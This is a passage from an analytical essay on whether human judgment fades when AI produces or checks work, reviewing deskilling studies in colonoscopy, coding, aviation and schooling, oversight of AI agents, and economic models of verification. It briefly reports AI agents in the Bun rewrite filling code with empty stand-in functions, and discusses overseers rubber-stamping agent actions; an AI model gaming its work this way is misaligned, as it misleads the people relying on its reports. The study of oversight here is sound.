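However, accidents became rarer while automation spread. When Bainbridge's paper came out, the United States often had two or three major airline accidents a year. When Strauch wrote, the country's most recent fatal accident involving a commercial jet had been in 2013. Strauch credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. Some of the equipment was automatic, such as systems that warn pilots about nearby terrain. Accident reports can show that the ironies happen, but because they don't cover the crashes that automation prevented, they can't show that the ironies outweigh the benefits.

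Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that people do more than wait for failures. They describe anaesthetic teams who went through an elaborate set-up before each heart operation to make a new monitoring system show blood pressure in a usable way. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the designers had not planned it. On this view, people improvise every day to make up for gaps in the design, and a company that replaces them loses adjustments that nobody wrote down.

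That is a good reason to think that work needs correcting and directing, but a weaker reason to think that only people can correct and direct it. Hollnagel and Dekker contrast flexible people with machines that accept only predefined inputs, but AI agents aren't limited to such inputs. The agents that filled Bun with empty stand-in functions were also improvising, though they did it badly.

### From control rooms to AI

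Early coding assistants put programmers out of the loop in much the same way. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) compares older research on automation with user studies of tools such as GitHub Copilot. In one of those studies, programmers using Copilot failed to finish tasks more often than programmers using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. Some said they couldn't use their intuition about where a bug might be. In another, people coped with the number of suggestions by scanning them for familiar keywords and structures.

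The speed comparison is weak evidence about the agents of 2026, which finish far larger jobs. Programmers' loss of intuition may well have worsened, since they now know even less about how the code was written.

People who supervise AI agents often have too much to look at, unlike Bainbridge's operators, who had too little. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It describes users who have to follow an agent's plans, actions and written reasoning while approving one request after another. Many stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced developers assume that an agent will do what its plan says, and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

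The phrase "ironies of automation" covers several problems with different remedies. Tired people recover with rest, people who have lost track of the work can catch up by reading, and people who have lost skill need practice to regain it. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues describe is tiredness or losing track of the work. Their evidence on lost skill includes users' own reports and early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. The connectivity finding doesn't show whether those people became worse at judging essays.

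They also describe a danger that didn't exist in the industrial plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers train AI models partly on human approval, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour smooth output over correct output. Their inattention would then make the next system harder to supervise.

One proposal from Mitchell and colleagues is to plant known mistakes in an agent's work and see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge considered something similar and advised against artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. This may matter less for AI, since Mitchell and colleagues worry about people who trust it too much.

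In *AI and the ironies of automation*, the blogger Uwe Friedrichsen takes up the remark about "riding on" old skills, pointing out that the people now supervising agents learned their jobs by doing them, so any loss of skill isn't visible yet. Friedrichsen rejects the reply that AI will become too good to need supervision, partly because systems based on language models are unlikely ever to be free of errors. But freedom from errors is too strict a standard, since a company could reasonably drop the human supervisor once the AI alone makes no more serious mistakes than the AI and supervisor make together.

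### When the work can wait

Bainbridge's advice depends on how much time people have. If a process can fail within a few seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, she says, they shouldn't build the process. With slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking. If a process can safely be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut the process down. She ends by noting that people who aren't under time pressure can be "impressive problem solvers".

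Most review of text, code and research can wait much longer than that. A pull request changes nothing until somebody merges it, so the reviewer doesn't need precise manual timing and can take a break, look things up or run another test. The half-hour limit doesn't directly apply either, because it comes from people watching for rare events, and a document stays the same while the reviewer looks away. Reviewers may still miss rare errors for other reasons. Losing track of the work is less a danger than a loss of time, though catching up on a large change could take as long as writing it.

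Some AI work is more like running a chemical plant, because agents can delete files or move money before anyone has time to object. Mitchell and colleagues want people to supervise such agents as they run, with better tools and more breaks. Bainbridge's reasoning suggests that a person is the wrong safeguard against the fastest failures, and that the agent needs automatic limits or shouldn't have the job. Mitchell and colleagues also make two proposals that fit this reasoning better. One is to specify what an agent may do without approval. The other is batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all the changes together. If the changes don't take effect until someone approves them, batch review gives people time to check even fast work.

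Reviewers can also be short of time even without an emergency. A company that uses agents to save time may not want to spend the time it saves on review.

More time doesn't help people who lack the necessary knowledge. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms went off almost immediately in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada. Strauch writes that for more than 17 hours the operators blamed a "column separation", a gap in the flow that can form where a pipeline rises and falls. They ran the pumps twice to close the gap, which pushed more oil out of the break. The supervisors they called in agreed with the wrong diagnosis. More than 800,000 gallons had spilled by the time an employee at the site told them what had happened. The operators' simulator training had become routine and hadn't prepared them for this.

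The ironies about knowledge therefore also apply to slow work. A reviewer of AI-written code still needs knowledge that comes from use and feedback, and gets less practice at finding faults as the AI makes fewer of them. The problem of the impossible task also partly remains. With enough time, a reviewer can follow a computer's steps, but extra time may not help if the AI's judgment is better than the reviewer's and nothing else can settle a disagreement.

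The remark about "riding on" old skills does not depend on speed, so it applies fully to AI. It is also the hardest to test. Strauch notes that airline pilots typically learn to fly on simple aircraft without automation, so even decades of aviation accident reports offer little evidence about supervisors who never did the work by hand.

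## Whether judgment fades without practice

Accident reports seldom record how skilled people were beforehand, so they can't show whether anyone's judgment had faded. A better test is to take the automation away and measure *unaided performance*, meaning how well people do without their usual help. Researchers have done this with pilots, doctors, programmers and school pupils, among others. Their results are relevant to both claims in premise 3, that only practice forms judgment and that only practice sustains it.

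### Four reasons to fail without AI

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second-year resident, a doctor in specialist training, who used AI to write a patient note. The note was flawless in structure and detail, but the resident struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. There are at least four possible explanations for this difficulty.

The resident may once have been able to reason through such a case but lost the ability through lack of use, which is *skill decay*. Or the resident may never have learned how, because AI had always done that part. The resident may also have known how but trusted the AI and not tried. Or the resident may have known plenty of medicine but not followed this patient's case, like the people in Endsley's experiments who had dropped out of the loop.

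*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the terms "deskilling" for losing a skill and "never-skilling" for failing to form one, and credits both terms to Berzin and Topol. It adds "mis-skilling" for learning the wrong thing from faulty AI output. The same doctor can have more than one of these problems, since even a doctor with long general experience may never have learned much about a particular rare illness.

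Only lost skills and skills that never formed bear directly on premise 3. Experts can defer to a machine even when their own skills are intact, which psychologists call automation bias, and someone who has lost track of a case can read the file. Researchers can rule out both problems by switching off the AI and giving everyone a fresh case, which leaves no advice to follow and nothing to catch up on. To tell a lost skill from one that never formed, they also need to know how well the same people did earlier.

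Even testing people without AI can mislead. In the experiment *Borrowed or kept?*, some people wrote with AI under instructions to adopt its output. Twenty minutes later, they reasoned worse without the tool than people who had never used it. Others had to commit to their own position before consulting the AI, and they did no worse than the non-users. People don't lose the ability to reason in 20 minutes, so the first group had probably just thought less about the subject.

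### Skills that people once had

In 1998, Arthur and colleagues pooled earlier research on skill decay. They found that people lose skills they don't use, and lose them faster in tasks that depend on thinking or accuracy than in physical ones (reported in Gan and Gan, 2026, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*). A 2020 study of safety-critical professions by Vlasblom and colleagues found that retention also depends on how good the initial training was, how often people refresh it and how complex the task is. Judgment is therefore unlikely to fade at a single rate.

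Judging work is mostly thinking, so it should be among the skills at greater risk of fading. Research on pilots is consistent with this. A pilot flying by hand has to steer, but also keep track of the plane's position, plan the next step and notice if an instrument has failed. In simulator tests that Casner and colleagues published in 2014, pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their manual control better than these thinking skills. Bainbridge worried about losing both, but the loss of manual control may be the smaller problem.

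Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual precision approach, in which the pilot lines the plane up with the runway without the autopilot. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school did. If pilots kept whatever skill they had built, total experience should have mattered more. In 2010, Ebbatson and colleagues had found a similar link between recent flying and performance.

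Neither of those studies assigned pilots to practise or not. Pilots who fly by hand more often may do so because they are good at it, or because their routes involve more landings. Gan and Gan say that none of the evidence they review isolates the effect of a change in practice on later ability.

The clearest example of skill loss comes from accounting. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team looked at accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This fits premise 3 well, but the loss followed more than ten years of automation and involved tasks the accountants had stopped doing altogether.

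### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence about AI covers a much shorter period and comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

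*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

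Before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, with the AI off, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Chance is an unlikely explanation for this drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), but its true size is very uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

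Skill decay may not explain this drop, although it looks like the cause and many people have reported it as such. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the result. But the doctors were no longer doing the suspended screening, so their total workload may have grown less than the number of examinations in the study.

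The patients may also have been different. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

I think one result in the paper deserves more attention than it has had. In the months after the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with it, which is lower than their own earlier rate without it, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The data fit two explanations. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the detection rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the second explanation, that dependence on AI had made the unaided examinations worse and so made the AI look more helpful than it was. They think this could also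 have inflated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials.

The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. By my calculation, those five doctors account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, although they did about a quarter of the later examinations. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Some of the drop could be regression to the mean, in which a few unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

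Even if the AI did cause the drop, lack of practice is a doubtful explanation. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and they did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, not far short of the 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. A doctor who has learned to rely on the AI's marks might search less thoroughly on a day without them. That would be a habit of attention rather than a lost skill. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped to show whether this happened.

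Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors who use AI shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They don't consider this harmful so long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. If they are right, doctors should have improved at those other parts of the job, but nobody measured this. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

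### The follow-up studies

A trial published in June 2026 is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

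| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. They seem to have kept part of that gain after the AI was removed, but the three who started with the lowest detection rates did only 56 of the group's 476 later examinations. When the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, this remaining gain almost disappeared. The experienced doctors showed no significant gain or loss. After the same adjustment, their odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The corresponding fall in Poland was 30%.

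The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect might wear off once doctors stop using AI. The studies also used different measures, so a doctor who became worse at finding very small growths would do worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. And since the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, some of them may have paid it little attention and had little chance to become dependent on it.

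A Japanese study comes closer to the Polish conditions. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 examinations over three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates got better. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Over three years, doctors could also have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

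The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that, in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, and found more of the larger adenomas there too. It suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. That would be a problem with using the AI, not evidence that anyone had lost a skill, but it is a reason not to treat the detection rate as a complete measure of a doctor's judgment.

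*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (2026), classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning it rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. That still seems about right with the later studies included. Experienced doctors who use AI on some days may do worse on the days without it, but there is little evidence so far that they lose the underlying skill within months.

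### Skills that never form

All the experienced doctors in these studies had learned to examine a bowel before they had AI. The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can assign learners at random to work with or without AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio to do two short tasks with it. Trio is a collection of ready-made code that helps Python programs do several things at once. Half the programmers could consult an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood the main ideas, could read code and could find errors in it, skills Shen and Tamkin chose because people need them to supervise AI. The quiz had no questions on writing code.

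The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The largest gap was on the questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. (They did not plan the breakdown by type of question in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap.)

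More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the group without AI did better at every level of experience. So experienced workers can also fail to learn new skills when their work changes and they let AI handle the new part.

People in the AI group used the assistant in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted them into six patterns of use.

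| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
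| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. Five of them had the AI write code for them and averaged 75%. If the result held up, it would count against the word "only" in premise 3, because these people learned to judge code they had not written. But five people is a small sample, and they chose how to use the AI. People who ask for explanations may have done well anyway.

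The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the AI group would catch up after a few weeks of using Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than a chat assistant, since people using a chat assistant at least have to think about what to ask. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger study of school mathematics. They randomly assigned nearly 1,000 high-school pupils to practise in the ordinary way, with an unrestricted chatbot, or with an AI tutor that guided them without simply giving the answer. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports that practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than in ordinary practice. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had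 practised without AI, and pupils who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group.

A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought both tools a great success. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the tutor differed from the chatbot in its instructions and guardrails, so the underlying model was not the problem. But the tutor's pupils learned no more than those without AI, even though they more than doubled their practice scores.

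AI can help more when the person does the work and the AI comments on it. The same review describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. On most measures they improved by 0.98 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to roughly the 84th percentile of the original group. This is evidence that practice helps and that AI need not interfere with it.

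### Help that people keep

The main counter-example is a study of 5,172 customer-support agents during the introduction of an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. Tsipursky reports that agents who had been using the assistant kept some of their gains during outages. Less experienced agents had also started to communicate more like the best ones.

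Those agents did not fall back to where they began, so using AI does not always stop people from learning. Tsipursky suggests that feedback made the difference. An agent who edits a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and tries again with the next one, whereas a pupil who copies a solution learns only that the solution exists. None of these studies tested that explanation directly. The outage evidence also comes from one firm, and beginners at this skill may need little more than a good example.

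Other workplace studies found that the benefit did not last. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which AI helped consultants without technical training do data science. The researchers called the AI an "exoskeleton" because the consultants lost the extra ability when they lost access to it, though they were no worse than before.

### Doing the work and finding its faults

Premise 3 is about the ability to judge work, and most of these studies measured something else.

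| Study | What people did without help | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Haslbeck and Hoermann | Flew an approach by hand | Doing the work |
| Rinta-Kahila's team | Routine accounting tasks | Doing the work |
| Bastani and colleagues | Solved mathematics problems | Doing the work |
| Customer-support study | Answered customers | Doing the work |
| Budzyń, Pedersen, Okumura and their colleagues | Looked for growths in the bowel | Finding faults, but in a patient |
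| Shen and Tamkin | Answered questions about code | Partly finding faults in code |

It is hard to tell whether Casner's study of pilots is about doing a task or checking one, since the thinking that manual flight requires includes noticing when something is wrong. Colonoscopy is fairly close to checking, because a doctor looking for what the AI missed has to search the same bowel wall for the same growths. A doctor who gets worse at searching therefore also gets worse at catching the AI's omissions. The colonoscopy evidence is less informative about checking that involves following an argument or questioning a design.

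Doing work and judging it draw on some of the same knowledge, as Kruger and Dunning's grammar students showed, so someone who can no longer do the work will probably become a worse judge of it, though it is unclear how much worse. A programmer who reviews AI's code all day has stopped practising writing code but gets a great deal of practice at judging it, and none of these studies followed anyone like that. The pilots and accountants had stopped using the skills they lost. Reviewers might keep their judgment by reviewing, provided that they find out when they have missed something.

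So "only practice" is too strong, at least if practice means producing the work oneself. There is good evidence that skills decay over years without use, and it suggests that thinking skills decay somewhat more than manual control. The evidence that experienced people lose their judgment after a few months of using AI is weak. For learners, the randomised experiments provide good evidence that handing over the work prevents some skills from forming, but also that the effect depends on what the learner still has to do. A more defensible version of premise 3 would be that people form and keep judgment by working things out for themselves and learning whether they were right. Doing the job used to ensure that they did this. People who use AI can still do it, but they no longer have to in order to finish the job.

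This weaker premise still supports a version of the second conclusion, since many people will take the quicker route unless something stops them. In the coding experiment, the four people who had the AI write everything finished first. A separate question is how quickly such people would lose the ability to catch errors in work they already understand. Gan and Gan propose a study that would help answer it by recording what work people still do after AI arrives and repeatedly testing how many errors they can find without AI.

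## When better AI raises or lowers the value of human skill

If people who use AI let their judgment fade, the harm depends on how much that judgment would have been worth. The first conclusion holds that judgment becomes worth more as AI improves, because human skill complements AI capital. Several economic models support this, but one by Gan and Gan suggests the opposite, mainly because it is about AI that checks work, while the others are mostly about AI that produces it.

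### A test for complements

Let F(S, A) be the value of an organisation's work when its people have skill S and its AI has capability A. The gain from a little more skill is the derivative ∂F/∂S. Skill and AI are complements if this gain rises as the AI improves, which means that the cross-derivative is positive:

∂²F / ∂S ∂A > 0.

They are substitutes if it is negative.

Suppose a software company saves $100,000 a year in prevented faults by training its reviewers, and then buys a better AI system. If the same training now saves $150,000, skill and AI are complements. If it saves only $20,000, they are substitutes, even if the company has fewer faults than before.

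A better coding agent can raise the value of human skill by giving reviewers more code to review, while a better automated reviewer can lower it by leaving them fewer faults to find. In the Bun rewrite, copies of the same model did both jobs, so a single new model could have both effects at once.

### When output outgrows the reviewers

The example in which the checked share of work falls from 60% to 40% comes from a formula in Gan's model:

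share checked = m + (1 − m) × V / (kG), up to a maximum of 1.

Here m is the share of checking that computers can do by fixed rules, G is the number of outputs, k is the expert time each output needs, and V is the expert time available. In the example, m is 0.2, and the ratio of available to needed expert time, V/(kG), falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when the number of outputs doubles.

Experts are scarcer after the doubling, but in this formula an extra hour of their time is no more valuable. Suppose there were 1,000 outputs at first and the experts covered 400 of them. With 10% more time, they could have covered another 40. With 2,000 outputs, they still cover 400, and 10% more time still adds 40. With only 400 outputs, they could already cover everything, so an extra hour would be worth nothing. More output therefore raises the value of expert time only at the point where the experts become fully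 busy, and after that the value stays level.

The value of human skill could keep rising if experts picked the most important outputs to check, since the best 400 outputs out of 2,000 probably matter more than the best 400 out of 1,000. But someone has to know which outputs matter before checking them.

The formula also holds expert time fixed, which is realistic only in the short run. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8%. Gan and Gan report that the number of reviewers more than doubled, in the first year of a rule that required authors to review. The number of area chairs, who weigh up the reviews and help make the decisions, grew by only 31.9%, so each had more papers to handle. Gan finds that papers have continued to get about four reviews each since 2021, but that the reviews have become shorter since 2022 and the reviewers less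 confident. The formula would count all these papers as checked. A shortage of experts may therefore lead to thinner checks rather than fewer. (These records don't show how much of the growth came from AI.)

The pressure on experts' time also varies with the kind of work. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that AI is most useful for work that has no easy check, such as unfamiliar modelling problems and research-level arguments, and that verifying this work requires full competence. In Gan's terms, m is low and k is high here, so experts run out of time sooner.

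### What people can afford to check

Whether a company hires more experts depends partly on what they cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task in the economy. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows. The cost of verifying it is

wage of the verifier × time until the outcome is known / experience of the verifier.

The time until the outcome is known ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost, even if the review takes only an hour, because the verifier is responsible for the result until then. Experience lowers this cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

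A company uses AI for a task if AI is cheaper than a worker, and has a person verify the result if that costs less than the company is willing to pay. Catalini and colleagues define the *measurability gap* as the share of tasks AI can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to verify. For example, if AI can do 60 tasks out of 100 cheaply and people can afford to verify 50, the gap is 10 points. But those 50 may include tasks that AI can't yet do. If only 35 tasks are in both groups, companies might give AI the other 25 it can do cheaply, even though nobody can afford to verify the results. The paper acknowledges that the risk comes from these 25 tasks.

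In the model, AI's work adds to production only if people can verify it. The model combines verified AI work with human judgment using a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If each power is one half, quadrupling the amount of verified AI work doubles the gain from an extra unit of human judgment.

This result is an assumption, since any Cobb-Douglas function makes its inputs complements, so it is weaker support for the first conclusion than it appears. Catalini and colleagues also reclassify any check that becomes measurable, such as a software test, as execution. "Human judgment" in their model therefore means whatever judgment computers have not yet taken over, and that remainder could be small even if it is very valuable.

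Their account of prices is more informative because it shows how skill can be scarce and still go unused. Suppose wages rise faster than experience, so that a reviewer with four times the experience earns eight times as much per hour. If the better reviewer needs a quarter of the time, each check costs twice as much. Companies will pay for the better reviewer where mistakes are expensive for them, as in healthcare or finance. Where the harm falls on other people, they may release the work unchecked, and the unchecked 60% in the earlier example would then not raise anyone's wages.

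The model also allows AI to do the verifying, at a cost that falls as computing power gets cheaper. This would appear to close much of the gap, but Catalini and colleagues think the resulting confidence would be false, because the AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks. Their case for human verifiers depends heavily on that claim.

### Jobs with several tasks

Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a similar conclusion about skill without assuming that AI's work needs checking. Their model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The economist Michael Kremer used that disaster in 1993 to illustrate production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. In this kind of production, the quality of the final product is found by multiplying together the quality of each step.

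In the version that *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains, a worker with h hours divides them equally among n tasks. The quality of each task is a × h/n, where a is the worker's skill. If a machine takes over k tasks and does each with quality θ, the worker can spread the same hours over the remaining n − k. Output is then

θᵏ × (a × h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose a job has four tasks, and a machine does one of them exactly as well as the worker did. The worker now has a third more time for each of the other three, so output is (4/3)³, or about 2.4, times what it was. In this example, output rises as long as the machine's quality is more than 42% of the worker's.

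The same formula gives the gain from a little more skill. The table shows that gain relative to its size before automation.

| Tasks the machine does, out of four | Gain from skill if the machine is as good as the worker was | Gain from skill if the machine is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

As long as the worker and the machine each do at least one task, a better machine makes the worker's skill more valuable, so machine and skill are complements. Once the machine takes over the last task, the skill is worth nothing. One reader of *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* commented that under this model, white-collar workers would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

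Companies may also have more reason to automate the last task in a job than the earlier ones. Spending $10 million to automate a task is more attractive when it eliminates the whole job than when the worker is still needed for 19 other tasks. This matters for experts who only review AI's output, since their job may have just one task. An expert who also decides what to make and deals with clients is safer.

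A rise in the value of skill doesn't guarantee more jobs. A company might have ten workers who each make one calculator a day, until automation lets each of them make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, the company needs one worker. It will hire more workers if lower prices lead customers to buy more than ten times as many. The same applies to experts whose tools let them review more work.

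The O-ring model supports the first conclusion if evaluation is one of the tasks people keep. Premise 4 is that they will keep it, but the model gives no reason to think so.

### Bottlenecks outside the office

Science offers some evidence of what becomes scarce when AI makes other tasks easier. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

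Of the scientists who saved time by using AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saved seven hours a week, a quarter would be an hour and three-quarters. The scientists came from online panels, which may have included too many frequent AI users. Google, which sells AI, ran the study with MIT researchers.

These figures show that checking takes real effort in 2026, but the new bottleneck is often something other than expert judgment. As Codreanu told Hall, a computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, while researchers who predict what a protein does have to make the protein and test it in a living system. If AI suggests ten times as many proteins, the laboratory may need more equipment and technicians before it needs more people who can judge a hypothesis. Expert judgment also becomes more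 valuable if it helps the laboratory choose which few proteins to test.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) offers a hint that skilled people give more attention to harder work. It studied over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests, and did so more often for kinds of requests that needed more scientific expertise. But a follow-up could be a request for clarification or revision rather than a check, and how often scientists followed up doesn't show how much their expertise improved the result.

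### When AI does the checking

So far, AI has added to the work that experts might check. Gan and Gan ask what happens to the value of the experts' skill when AI also helps with the checking. They use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to measure how well people can tell a signal from noise.

Suppose a reviewer gives each piece of work a suspicion score. Faulty work tends to score higher than sound work, but scores vary within each group, so the two groups overlap. The reviewer's *sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the two average scores in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 is guessing.

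The reviewer rejects everything above some threshold. A threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average for sound work wrongly rejects 5% of sound work. The share of faulty work that the reviewer catches is then

detection = Φ(d′ − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Fixing the rate of false alarms matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault.

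Sensitivity comes from three sources, which add up when it is squared:

d′² = 0.25 + skill + checker.

The 0.25 represents what people without special training can see for themselves. The squares of the sources' contributions are added for the same reason that averaging four independent measurements halves the noise, so four times as much evidence doubles d′.

With neither skill nor a checker, d′ is the square root of 0.25, or 0.5, so detection is Φ(−1.145), or about 13%. A skill of 2.46 raises d′ to 1.646 and detection to 50%. The next table repeats this calculation for the three automated checkers in Gan and Gan's paper. The last column shows how much output would have to grow for the same skill to catch as many extra errors as it does without a checker.

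| Strength of the checker | Detection without skill | Detection with a skill of 2.46 | Gain in percentage points | Growth in output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 12.6% | 50.0% | 37.4 | |
| 2.25 | 47.5% | 72.0% | 24.5 | 1.5 times |
| 6.25 | 81.7% | 91.1% | 9.4 | 4 times |
| 16 | 99.1% | 99.6% | 0.48 | 77 times |

A person with this skill catches about 374 more of every 1,000 errors when there is no checker, but only about five more with the best of the three checkers. By the formal test, skill and the checker are therefore substitutes.

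The skill does, though, prevent a larger share of missed errors when used with the best checker. It cuts them by 57%, from about 8.5 in 1,000 to 3.7, compared with 43% when there is no checker. An organisation for which each missed error is a disaster might still pay a great deal to prevent roughly five more per 1,000.

Some recent projects have come close to a 77-fold increase in output. By Sumner's estimate, the Bun rewrite did in 11 days what would have taken three engineers a year, about 100 times what one engineer would have done in that time. Few organisations could increase all their output that much, but a tenfold increase would have a similar effect if each error also cost eight times as much. If better AI makes fewer errors, output has to grow even more. Halving the error rate would raise the required increase from 77-fold to about 155-fold.

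But skilled people have to review all the extra work, and each hour of review still finds only a 77th as many extra errors as it would without a checker, however much output there is. The total value of skill can therefore recover while the value of an expert's hour does not. Organisations could do better by sending experts only the cases where the checker's confidence is low.

With the weaker checkers, a fairly ordinary increase in output would restore the total value. So whether better AI raises or lowers the value of human skill depends on whether output or the quality of automated checking grows faster, and by how much.

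### Relying on the checker

Gan and Gan then let organisations decide how much skill to maintain, given what practice and training cost. Each organisation in the model bears the full cost of the errors it misses and knows that skill fades. The results below apply to organisations whose checker has worked for a long time and then fails.

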